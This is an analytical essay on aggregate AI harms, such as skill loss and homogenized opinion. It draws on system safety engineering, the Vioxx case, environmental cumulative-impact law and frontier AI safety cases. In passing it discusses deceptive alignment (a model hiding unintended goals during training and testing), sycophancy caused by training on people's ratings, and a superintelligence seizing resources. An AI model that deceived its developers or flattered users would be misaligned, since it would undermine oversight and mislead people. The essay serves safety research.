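Leveson argues for starting with the larger system, using the example of an automatic door. Someone who studies or tests only the door will find the hazard that it closes on a person, but will miss hazards that depend on where the door is installed. A door in a building must also open during a fire, and a train door must not open while the train is moving. Leveson therefore has analysts work from the top down, first identifying the hazards of the train and then giving the door's designers a list of things the door must never do. By the same reasoning, somebody has to derive each AI provider's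 limit from an analysis of everyone affected.

### Harm that nobody finds by checking acts singly

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an extreme example of such harm in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day every victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their routine, so that each turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as before, yet no torturer has made anyone noticeably worse off. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

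An inspector who judged each torturer separately would count a thousand serious harms under the old routine and none under the new one, but one who examined the victims would correctly count a thousand under both.

Li and colleagues believe that AI safety work is prone to a similar mistake, which they call trajectory neglect. People underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use because they focus on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. The paper gives three reasons why these harms are hard to see.

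An engineered pandemic is easy to imagine, and a reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a user who gradually becomes less willing to consider other views leaves no comparable record. Such changes are also hard to attribute to an AI system. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, or the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both. Measuring these changes is difficult too. A test of outputs has a target behaviour and a scoring procedure, whereas a researcher studying changes in people must choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time. Even then, an average over all users may hide a group that is doing badly.

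Organizations can unintentionally make this worse. A failure with a clear record is easier to reproduce and assign to a team, so a company may come to judge safety only by the failures it can count.

Much of the paper's evidence comes from social media. In one study, people became more likely to express moral outrage after their earlier outraged posts got positive feedback. In another, some adolescents felt better when they used social media, some felt worse, and some felt much the same. Li and colleagues use these findings to suggest what researchers should measure in AI systems, but don't assume that the effects will be the same.

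They also limit their thesis. They don't rank accumulative harms above existential threats or treat every change in a user as a harm, since good advice is supposed to change people and some studies have found that AI companions reduce loneliness in the short term. Anyone who claims harm must, in their view, specify an adverse outcome and examine how AI use contributed to it. They worry that the remedy, searching users' histories for harmful patterns, may lead providers to build psychological profiles of users.

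Trajectory neglect is a good reason to study people as well as outputs, but it doesn't settle where the boundary should go. Much of what Li and colleagues recommend is work for providers, such as reporting which memory settings they tested, and a provider boundary could include that. The paper's main support for a wider boundary is its observation that an interaction history leaves out a lot, including the user's other sources of advice and what happens in the rest of their life.

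### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies the idea of accumulation to a whole civilization. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. People who discuss existential risk from AI usually imagine one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a trivial goal. Kasirzadeh proposes a second possibility, the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

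The two kinds of risk have different causal structures:

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each with local effects |
| Spread | Rapidly through the whole of society | Along particular links between sectors |
| Development | Accelerates in one direction, with nothing to counteract it | Disruptions amplify one another, with some recoveries, while society becomes less able to correct itself |

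To illustrate the accumulative kind, suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 10, and each of five disruptions lowers this limit by 1. A shock of 6 would have done no lasting damage before the disruptions, but afterwards it is more than the society can absorb. None of the disruptions was close to a catastrophe, and an investigator who looked only at the final shock would miss most of the explanation.

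Kasirzadeh's illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. By then, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, job losses and rights violations have damaged trust and destabilized the economy. AI-driven cyberattacks cut off electricity on three continents. The blackouts crash already fragile markets, disinformation hinders attempts to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

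Kasirzadeh does not write a hazard analysis, but the accumulative hypothesis has the same two parts as the Handbook's definition of a hazard. The weakened resilience is the system state, and the trigger is the condition that turns this state into a loss. An analyst could try to write the weakened resilience as a hazard. "Society is fragile" would be too vague, but "the electricity companies cannot restore power within a week of an attack" describes a state that somebody could test for and prevent.

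The scenario shows that such a chain of events is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds to other work and recommends computer simulations to refine the hypothesis. The paper considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would hide it. This is a fair defence of the description, but it doesn't yet provide a way to measure how close a society is to the limit.

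The two hypotheses also lead to different proposals for governance. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh suggests central control, similar to the international regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, separate bodies would monitor particular sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do to watch for risks to the whole financial system. It is less clear what these bodies could do once they found a problem. An analysis of drug safety in the United States shows how engineers can address that question for a whole population.

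### The Vioxx analysis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. It was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and by December it had more than 40% of new prescriptions in its class. In March 2000, Merck announced the results of a trial comparing Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen. Vioxx was safer for the digestive tract, but patients who took it had twice the risk of cardiovascular problems. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the other patients' hearts. It kept selling Vioxx until September 2004, when a trial against a placebo also found nearly twice the risk of a heart attack or stroke with long-term use.

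Leveson cites an FDA scientist's estimate that Vioxx was associated with more than 27,000 heart attacks or deaths. Couturier (2010), in *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP*, makes the stronger claim that the drug killed nearly the same number of people.

Each heart attack happened to one person, so in principle the harm was additive. But it was hard to recognize in any one case, because people who don't take Vioxx have heart attacks too. If a doctor has 50 patients on a drug that raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 2%, the chance that at least one of them has a heart attack during the year rises from about 40% to about 64%, so seeing one heart attack would tell the doctor very little about the drug. But among a million patients, the same drug would cause 10,000 extra heart attacks a year.

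Leveson, Couturier and colleagues, in *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*, used STAMP to study how the drug safety system had let this happen. They began with a goal for the whole system, to provide safe and effective drugs that improve the long-term health of the American people. They then named two losses: patients get a treatment that harms their health, or they don't get a treatment they need.

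From these losses they derived three hazards:

- The public is exposed to an unsafe drug. For example, the label may not give the correct conditions for safe use, or nobody may respond properly after an approved drug turns out to be unsafe.
- Patients take drugs unsafely, perhaps in a dangerous combination or at the wrong dose.
- Patients do not get an effective treatment they require. They may be unable to afford it, or no company may have developed it.

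The first hazard is a state of a population, and it passes the Handbook's tests because it leads to deaths in a worst-case environment and the system can do its job without being in this state. "Patients are taking drugs" would fail as a hazard for the same reason as "aircraft in flight", since the system's purpose is for people to take drugs.

The hazard's wording does include "unsafe", which the Handbook tells analysts to avoid. Leveson and colleagues explain that in medicine a "safe" drug may mean one with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. That definition doesn't set a numerical threshold, but the hazard is usable because the FDA decides drug by drug what is acceptable. It isn't obvious which institution could decide what range of views in a public is acceptable.

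Because of the third hazard, the FDA can't make the system safe by banning all drugs, even though a ban would eliminate exposure to unsafe ones. Leveson and colleagues contrast this with the accidental launch of a missile, where doing nothing is usually safe. Prescribing a drug and not prescribing it both carry risks, which they call a risk/risk situation. The system has to keep both risks low, and a measure against one may increase the other. For instance, longer trials would reveal more side effects but would delay treatment for people who need it.

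AI tools that diagnose disease create a similar conflict. If an analyst lists only the loss of physicians' skill, the obvious remedy is to remove the tool. Adding "patients do not get an accurate diagnosis that was available" to the list means that the remedy must also preserve the tool's benefit.

### Who was supposed to prevent it

The next step was to draw the control structure. Congress is at the top and controls the FDA partly through the agency's budget. The FDA controls which drugs companies may sell, and doctors control patients' access by writing prescriptions. Information flows the other way when patients tell doctors about side effects and doctors report them to the FDA. The diagram also includes insurers, medical journals, researchers, patient groups and Merck's investors, because all of them influenced what doctors prescribed or what the FDA knew.

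For each controller, Leveson and colleagues described its responsibilities, the pressures on it, what it believed about the drug, and the unsafe actions it took or could take. An action might be unsafe because it came too late. For example, an FDA advisory panel recommended a warning about Vioxx's possible effect on the heart in February 2001, but the warning didn't appear on the label until April 2002, 14 months later.

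They then performed a gap analysis, checking whether each safety goal had at least one controller responsible for it. They found no obvious gaps, but several controllers sometimes had the same responsibility. For example, the FDA, the drug companies and doctors were all supposed to watch for side effects. This overlap helps if they share what they know, but if each relies on the others, a problem can go unnoticed.

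The same check would be useful for AI. An analyst could take the goal of having enough radiologists who can work during an outage and look for the hospital, licensing board or company responsible for it. There may be none, which would be a more basic failure than the one in drug safety, or there may be several, each assuming that another is testing the radiologists.

Leveson and colleagues modelled two feedback loops to explain why nobody corrected the problem sooner. In the first, more prescriptions bring in more money, and the company spends some of it on marketing, which leads to more prescriptions. In the second, more prescriptions lead to more reports of side effects, which make doctors prescribe less. If both loops work quickly, doctors should end up prescribing the drug only when the benefits outweigh the risks.

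With Vioxx, the second loop was much too slow. Doctors had written millions of prescriptions by the time anyone recognized the first severe side effects, and more time passed before researchers published data on serious harm. The FDA's reporting system was so unreliable that its scientists turned to the records of Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare provider whose database covered 1.4 million members. They found that patients on Vioxx were more likely to have a heart attack or sudden cardiac death than patients on a rival drug.

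This finding required a comparison group, which researchers had because millions of people similar to those who took Vioxx, itself used by millions, took something else. If nearly everyone in a profession uses AI, researchers may have no such group, in which case they will need measurements from before the profession adopted it.

The analysis also found an incentive against looking for harm. Drug companies must by law tell the FDA everything they learn about side effects, which gives them a reason to avoid studies that might find some. A rule that made AI providers report signs that their users were being harmed could have the same effect, unless it also required them to do the studies.

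Leveson and colleagues could only partly validate their models in the Vioxx study. They had experts from drug companies, healthcare, the FDA and universities review the models, and they could check some parts against data, but for much of the rest the data were secret or did not exist. They therefore used the models to reason about which way a change would push the system rather than calculate how many people it would save. A population boundary would let analysts of AI and public opinion include the relevant causes, but they should expect to have even less data for measuring them.

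### Starting from the affected resource

Cumulative effects assessment, a method from environmental law, is another way to analyse a whole population of harmful acts, without a list of hazards. The assessor chooses something people want to protect, such as a river, and adds up all the effects on it.

The classic legal definition of a cumulative impact, which closely matches aggregate harm, comes from regulations that the US Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978 under the National Environmental Policy Act. The regulations defined it as the effect of a proposed action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who carried them out. Under this definition, such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over a period of time.

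The method has four main steps. The assessor chooses the affected resource, sets a baseline for its condition, adds up the effects of all the relevant actions, and compares the total with a limit on what the resource can withstand. Suppose a river carries 100 units of water in a dry summer and its fish need 60. Existing farms take 34, and a new farm asks for permission to take 2. That would leave 64, which seems safe. But if a factory that will take another 5 is likely to open upstream next year, the assessor gets

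100 − 34 − 2 − 5 = 59,

which is less than the fish need.

The baseline determines what people notice. If each assessor compares a new farm only with the river's current flow, every farm will seem to take 2% or 3% of the water. The river can lose a third of its flow without any assessment recording a large loss.

The steps would also work for the radiologists. The resource is the number who can read scans unaided, the baseline is 100, and the limit is 20. The assessor would subtract those who lost the skill through either company's product and those who left for other reasons, such as retirement. If a third company then wanted to sell its software in the region, the assessor would also subtract the losses expected from that software.

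A STAMP analysis of the same region would begin with losses and hazards and then identify the people who could prevent them. The environmental method focuses on the condition of the resource. It needs neither a list of unsafe actions nor a diagram of who controls whom, so it is easier to start when nobody is clearly in charge. But when the total exceeds the limit, the method doesn't determine who should cut back. In practice the burden may fall on the latest applicant, although the new farm's 2 units do no more damage than any other 2. The US law is also procedural, in that a federal agency must study the effects of its decision but may approve the project anyway.

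The legal requirement has recently become much weaker. According to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the Council on Environmental Quality had no authority to issue binding regulations, and President Trump ordered the Council to rescind them in January 2025. The Council removed the regulations through an interim rule in February 2025, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final on 8 January 2026.

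The Act remains in force, but since the repeal the United States has had no government-wide regulation that defines cumulative effects or requires agencies to assess them. The repeal left agencies bound by their own regulations, many of them decades old, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. Some agencies have since changed theirs. In February 2026, the Department of the Interior rescinded more than 80% of its regulations under the Act, including the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* reports.

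The Supreme Court also narrowed what agencies must study. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), it ruled that the agency responsible for a planned railway to carry oil out of Utah did not have to study the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. These were separate projects, and the agency had no authority over them. Leveson gives a similar reason for holding designers responsible only for what they can control. But if every agency studies only its own projects, nobody has to add up the combined effects.

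None of this makes the method unsound, and an analyst could still use it for AI. But it shows that a wide boundary depends on political support. An assessment that counts everyone's actions takes longer and costs more than one limited to a single project, so the people who want the project approved have a reason to object.

### Does a wider boundary leave anyone in control?

A critic could object that nobody is in charge of a whole population, so hazards defined at that boundary are only descriptions of social problems. The Vioxx case is a good test of this objection because the FDA had more power over that drug than any public body is likely to have over what people believe.

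Ashby's four conditions for a controller show where the FDA fell short and what Congress changed with a new law in 2007:

| Condition | The FDA during the sale of Vioxx | After the 2007 law |
|---|---|---|
| It has a goal | It had to ensure that drugs were safe and effective, but industry fees gave part of the agency a reason to keep drugs on the market | The goal was the same, and Congress raised the target for industry fees |
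| It can affect the system | It could refuse to approve a drug and send warning letters, but it negotiated over the label | It can change a label without the company's agreement |
| It can find out the system's state | Its reports of side effects were unreliable | It has $25 million a year for active monitoring |
| It has a model of the system | It did not know whether Vioxx harmed the heart or naproxen protected it | It can require further safety studies |

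The FDA's weakness is clearest in its dealings with Merck. Janet Woodcock of the FDA told PBS that the agency "negotiated with Merck" over the warning on Vioxx's label and remained sceptical of Merck's explanation until there were definitive data. But the FDA never ordered a placebo-controlled trial, which could have supplied those data. In April 2000 it recommended an animal study of Vioxx's effect on the heart, and nobody carried it out. Merck finally withdrew the drug because of a trial it had started in 2001 to find a new use for Vioxx, preventing growths in the colon.

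The objection is partly right. The public was exposed to an unsafe drug for years, until Merck, rather than the main regulator, voluntarily withdrew it.

However, the wide boundary also included Congress, which could give the FDA the powers it lacked. An analysis limited to Merck would have treated the FDA's powers as a fixed part of the environment. Leveson and colleagues could consider redesigning those powers, and they concluded that most of the changes in the 2007 law would help. A population boundary can therefore be useful even when no existing controller is strong enough, as long as it includes someone who can create or strengthen one.

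Leveson and colleagues also found problems that the law did not fix. The FDA office that monitors drugs after approval still only advised the office that approves them. The extra money came largely from the drug industry, which could add to the pressure to keep drugs on sale. And the law focused on the FDA, although doctors got much of their information from the companies' marketing. They recommended changes for nearly everyone in the control structure, including independent sources of information for doctors.

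Having many controllers creates a danger of its own, because their actions can conflict. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an air traffic controller and an automatic collision warning system gave the pilots conflicting instructions, both meant to prevent a collision. If a hospital, a licensing board and a software company all took steps to preserve radiologists' skills, somebody would have to make sure the steps were compatible.

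Drug safety also has advantages that other aggregate harms lack. A drug is a distinct product, the FDA must approve it before it is sold, and patients need a prescription to get it. Radiology is fairly similar, since hospitals choose the software and can test their own staff. People's opinions are a much harder case, because users can reach an assistant at any time without permission and switch to another if they dislike its answers. It is also doubtful that anyone should have the power to regulate opinion. A public body that could measure a country's opinions and keep their variety within limits would satisfy all four of Ashby's conditions, but many people would regard its existence as a loss in itself.

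## The view that aggregate harms belong outside the safety case

If a company had to prove that its assistant doesn't narrow the range of public opinion, it would need to measure what people think and adjust the assistant's answers to keep their views varied. Few people would want an AI company to regulate opinion. One way to avoid this is to leave such harms out of the company's safety case. The case would then cover what one system could do in its stated setting, and other institutions would deal with the gradual effects of everyone using AI.

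The safety-case proposals discussed below don't fully defend this division of labour, so the argument for it here is a reconstruction based on what safety cases are for and how they go wrong.

### Why a narrower case may be a better one

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process for a safety case. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator, uses it to decide whether to release the system. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

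The main claim must therefore be one that evidence can support before the decision. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A chance that small is hard to rule out, but the developer knows what to look for. It can test whether the model can help with an attack on that scale and, if so, add safeguards or not release it.

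Before release, there is hardly any evidence for or against the claim "this model will not make public opinion too uniform". There is no agreed threshold for "too uniform", the effect might take years to appear, and other companies' models would contribute to it. A reviewer who assumes that systems are unsafe until shown otherwise would have to reject every model, including harmless ones. The alternative, accepting an argument without evidence, would give false assurance.

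Safety engineers know this second problem well. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The review highlighted the danger that a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety".

A weak claim can also make a strong case harder to interpret. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of three independent claims about catastrophes. Their confidence that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86%. If the developer adds another independent claim, about public opinion, in which reviewers are only 50% confident, their confidence that all four are true is about 43%. A board that sees only this final figure can't tell whether the reviewers are worried about biological weapons or about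 effects on public opinion.

Another question is what the developer should do if the claim turns out to be false. Others can do things that the developer can't, and they don't need access to the model. A hospital can have its radiologists read some scans without software, a school can hold exams without AI, and a licensing board can test whether its members have kept a skill. Public researchers can survey users of every company's products.

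This reasoning doesn't cover additive harms such as fraud, because a provider can still monitor and reduce its own contribution to them. The case for exclusion is strongest for harms like homogenization, where the developer can neither see the harmful state nor correct it alone.

### Limits that proposals inherit

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that planning, when an organization sets the scope of its risk management, determines which kinds of impact it emphasizes and which stakeholders it consults. One would therefore expect proposals for frontier safety cases to give reasons for leaving out diffuse harms.

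Buhl and colleagues focus on catastrophic risks because the four companies that had published safety frameworks by then (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) did so. This practical reason does not show that safety cases should cover only catastrophic risks, and Buhl and colleagues add that safety cases could also address other risks.

The paper says in a footnote that safety cases may also need arguments about "the diffuse effects of widespread use of the system", but it sets these effects aside, again because existing frameworks focus on capabilities.

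This focus affects which arguments a developer can make. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability arguments, which claim that a system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Such an argument may work for biological weapons, since designing one takes expertise that a model may lack. It helps little with homogenization, because a model can make a million essays more alike without any dangerous capability. Buhl and colleagues list systemic risks among the open questions for inability arguments.

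Which harms a safety case covers is a separate question from which settings it covers. Buhl and colleagues don't require a safety case to be restricted to one narrow use, and they expect many to cover millions of people using a system for whatever they like. A developer could therefore analyse its whole deployment and still look only for catastrophes.

Feakins and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper to correct such proposals. Their case study uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which engineers break a safety claim into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The diagram places two hazardous events under this claim. One concerns a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model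 behaves well during training and testing while having goals its developers didn't intend. For each event, the developer must present evidence of the controls it used during development, at deployment and afterwards.

Feakins and colleagues call these two of many possible hazardous events, so the two are examples rather than a proposed limit. They are uneasy about defining harm as catastrophe. They ask whether giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. They also mention that sycophancy could amplify bias or cause psychological harm, harms that some definitions leave out.

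One of their examples shows how a narrow list of harms can mislead. A developer can't remove everything relevant to CBRN weapons from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of the model's answers). It then adds further training to reduce the remaining risk. But learning from people's ratings can also make a model more sycophantic. The "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the risks that remain, may choose to accept the risk of sycophancy.

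If the training made the model safer in one respect but slightly more flattering to every user, a safety case that covered only catastrophes would count the first effect and ignore the second. Even someone who wants a narrow safety case should want it to record the side effects of its safeguards, because the developer caused them and often has the best evidence about them.

Neither paper argues that diffuse harms belong outside the safety case. Buhl and colleagues took the limit from company policies, and Feakins and colleagues worked within it for the sake of an example.

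### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues, most of them at the University of York, want a wider scope. (Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote the paper with the case study.) They consider work on catastrophic capabilities essential but object that it examines models in isolation from where people use them. Their BIG argument is meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the ethical and social claims to the technical ones, and a grounded one follows established methods of safety engineering.

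The top layer of the safety case they propose is an ethical argument based on four principles from medical ethics: justice, doing good, avoiding harm and respect for people's autonomy. Its main claim is that the benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. The next layer is an argument about the whole system in its setting, followed by arguments about the AI models inside the system.

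This structure can include limits that apply across many uses. In one example, a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires must find 95% of the active wildfires it photographs in the area of interest and must not raise more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. Too many false alarms could send fire crews to the wrong places and leave them unavailable for real fires. The safety case therefore limits the monthly total of false alarms, and the operator can check that the limit is met.

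A safety case could also cover skill loss in a single hospital. Habli and colleagues say the system argument should cover staffing levels and over-reliance on AI. A hospital could add the claim that enough of its radiologists can read scans unaided during an outage, test that claim every year, and schedule more practice if it were false. The harm would then be part of the hospital's safety case rather than the model developer's.

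Homogenization is harder to include. If AI made everyone's opinions more alike to the same degree, the harm would be evenly distributed, so the fairness claim alone wouldn't reveal it. The developer would have to argue under the principle of avoiding harm that the loss of variety was acceptable. That would require a measure and a limit, which is the problem the narrower view started from. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. Their example of such a method is for a robot that helps people dress at home, where developers can work out with the people involved what privacy and dignity require. Developers would find it much harder to work out with a whole public how varied its opinions should be.

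The York proposal therefore undermines the argument for leaving skill loss out of the safety case when one organization can manage it. It gives less reason to think that a developer could make a testable claim about public opinion.

### What European law counts as systemic

If safety cases leave out aggregate harms, other rules may still cover them. The most promising term is "systemic risk" in the EU AI Act (2024), which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate such risks at the level of the Union. Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions:

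- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from a model to the many products that other companies build on it.

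Aggregate harms fit the second and third conditions well. A loss of diagnostic skill could damage public health, and a narrowing of opinion could affect society as a whole. Both could spread through products that share a model.

The first condition is the obstacle. Radiologists may lose their skill by relying on software that only finds lesions, which isn't a general-purpose model. If physicians used a general-purpose assistant instead, a lawyer could argue that they came to depend on it because it was so capable, but they might depend just as much on a cheaper, weaker model. Homogenization, likewise, may come from millions of people using one model rather than from anything only the most advanced models can do. Both harms could be included under a broad reading of "specific to", but not under a strict one.

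The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. Its Safety and Security chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Cumulative uplift could come under CBRN weapons or cyber offence, depending on the kind of attack. Harmful manipulation is the closest to homogenization, but it concerns the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, whereas opinions can converge without anyone trying to change them.

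Skill loss is not among the four. The chapter also asks signatories to identify other systemic risks, so a provider could add skill loss or homogenization to its own list. Whether it must depends on how the provider and the regulator interpret the definition of systemic risk. Even if a provider added them, it would assess only its own model, and somebody else would have to add up the effects of all providers' models.

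### What companies tell investors

Companies also record risks in their reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where they must disclose those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* compared these disclosures with the harms that occurred.

The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. They used AI models to sort both the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, such as privacy violations or false information, and reviewed samples by hand. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or did so in its next regular filing. They counted an incident as missed if the company did neither.

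| Incidents | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |
| Harm arose in the system's own outputs or behaviour | 1,107 | 44% |
| Harm arose in people's use of the system | 472 | 58% |
| Harm arose in wider systems, such as labour markets | 315 | 60% |
| System failures | 796 | 33% |
| Social system harms | 169 | 98% |

Under the coding rule, the fourth row includes the harms that exist only in aggregate. It also includes other harms to markets, institutions and the environment, so 60% is not the rate for aggregate harms alone. The 60% is also close to the figure for harms that arise in people's use.

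The last two rows group the incidents by type of risk instead, and the difference between them is much larger. Social system harms damage the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies missed all 65 incidents of harm to the information ecosystem, the type closest to a homogenization of beliefs. The share of system failures that companies missed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26, but the share of social system harms they missed barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

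The size of the gap depends partly on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the missed share of social system harms fell to 58%. A company that warned of inaccurate chatbot answers then also got credit for disclosing harm to the information ecosystem. The missed share of system failures stayed at 33%, so a substantial gap remained.

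*Whose Risks Count?* offers a plausible explanation. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, which makes the harm expensive for the company and therefore relevant to investors. If a harm affects the public, usually no individual has a claim. The researchers saw only the filings, not the costs, so they can't rule out that companies failed to mention some public harms that were expensive.

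The study probably understates the problem for aggregate harms. Incident databases depend on news coverage, and a profession that gradually loses a skill may never produce a newsworthy event. The sample also leaves out companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI. But these filings are for investors, and a company may manage a risk internally without mentioning it to them. The results therefore show that a company can leave social harms out of one of its main public accounts of risk for years, but not that companies ignore those harms.

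### How experts rank diffuse harms

If diffuse harms were minor, it might not matter much that nobody records them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare the same 24 types of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds in late 2025 and asked about the following five years.

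The experts expected that, without additional measures against AI risks, the most severe harm would come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information. The first two each scored 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Some of these top-ranked harms are diffuse. The centralization of power affects a whole society, and the danger from competition comes from several companies racing one another, so a safety case about one company's model could easily omit that danger.

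The experts also considered a scenario with practical safety measures in place. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which the study defines by thresholds such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The five included the centralization of power, and inequality and unemployment.

Skill loss and homogenization don't have categories of their own among the 24. Overreliance and the loss of human agency are the closest to skill loss, and damage to the information ecosystem is the closest to homogenized beliefs. The experts gave every category more than a 5% chance of a catastrophe even with the safety measures. This is a surprisingly high minimum. If the 24 risks were independent and each had exactly a 5% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be

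1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%.

The categories overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply a figure this high. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages. Saeri and colleagues treat the numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

The experts also judged who was responsible, based on who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Across the risks, they gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors, such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. These judgments are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers can leave social harms entirely to others, though they don't settle what belongs in a safety case.

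### Who takes over an excluded harm?

The main objection to a narrow safety case is that nobody may deal with the harms it leaves out. As in drug safety, developers, regulators and hospitals may each rely on the others to notice them.

Defenders of the narrow view can reply that an explicit exclusion makes this less likely. Buhl and colleagues want every safety case to state its scope, including its assumptions and the uses it doesn't cover, partly because this could help governments address the remaining risks. A statement that nobody has examined the effect on radiologists' skills is more useful to a regulator than a vague assurance that the software benefits society.

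But a statement of scope only helps if someone acts on it. Ziosi and colleagues don't count transferring a risk as mitigation, because a transfer doesn't reduce harm by itself. Feakins and colleagues describe the hazard log, in which an organization lists its hazards and can assign someone to deal with each one. An excluded harm could have a similar entry, except that the person responsible would work for another organization.

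For the region that needs 20 radiologists who can work without software, the developer could state in its safety case that the case doesn't cover capacity during an outage, and that the licensing board has agreed to monitor this. The developer would tell the board each year how many radiologists use its product. The board would test a sample of them, and if it estimated that fewer than 30 could still work unaided, it would require practice without the software. It could also ask the developer to reopen its safety case. The board would need the legal power to do all this and would have to accept the task before release.

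Some excluded harms can also undermine the safety case. Suppose a developer argues that its model poses little biological risk because public health laboratories would quickly detect an outbreak. If the laboratories' staff lose that skill because they rely on AI, the developer's argument fails even though its model hasn't changed. The developer can leave it to others to address the skill loss, but it has to list the laboratories' ability to detect outbreaks as an assumption and check that it still holds.

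It is much less clear who could take over responsibility for homogenization. An AI safety institute might measure how similar people's writing has become, but *Whose Risks Count?* notes that such institutes can't impose fines. Some regulators can, including Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which can fine online services up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But they can only fine a company for breaking a rule, and no company breaks a rule when its users come to agree with one another. If no institution accepts responsibility for the harm, the safety case should state this, so that whoever approves the release knows that nobody is managing it.

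## Skill loss: can a harmful state of a population be defined and traced to AI?

The region whose 100 radiologists could no longer work without software was an invented example, but researchers have started to look for the same loss of skill in real people, mostly endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera), students and programmers. An analyst can write skill loss as a hazard only if somebody can define and measure the state of the profession. To set a limit for one AI company, somebody also has to find out how much of the loss AI causes.

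A profession can run short of a skill in two ways. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* (2026) uses "deskilling" for experts who stop practising and get worse, and "never-skilling" for novices who never learn the skill. Never-skilling is slower and easier to miss. Suppose that 4 of the 100 radiologists retire each year and none of their replacements learns to read scans unaided. After ten years, 60 can still do it, and after 20 years only 20 can. Researchers who tested the same people every year would miss the shortage, because nobody's skill has declined.

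### Deskilling: the evidence from colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. In late 2021, four centres in Poland installed AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. For a trial, the centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

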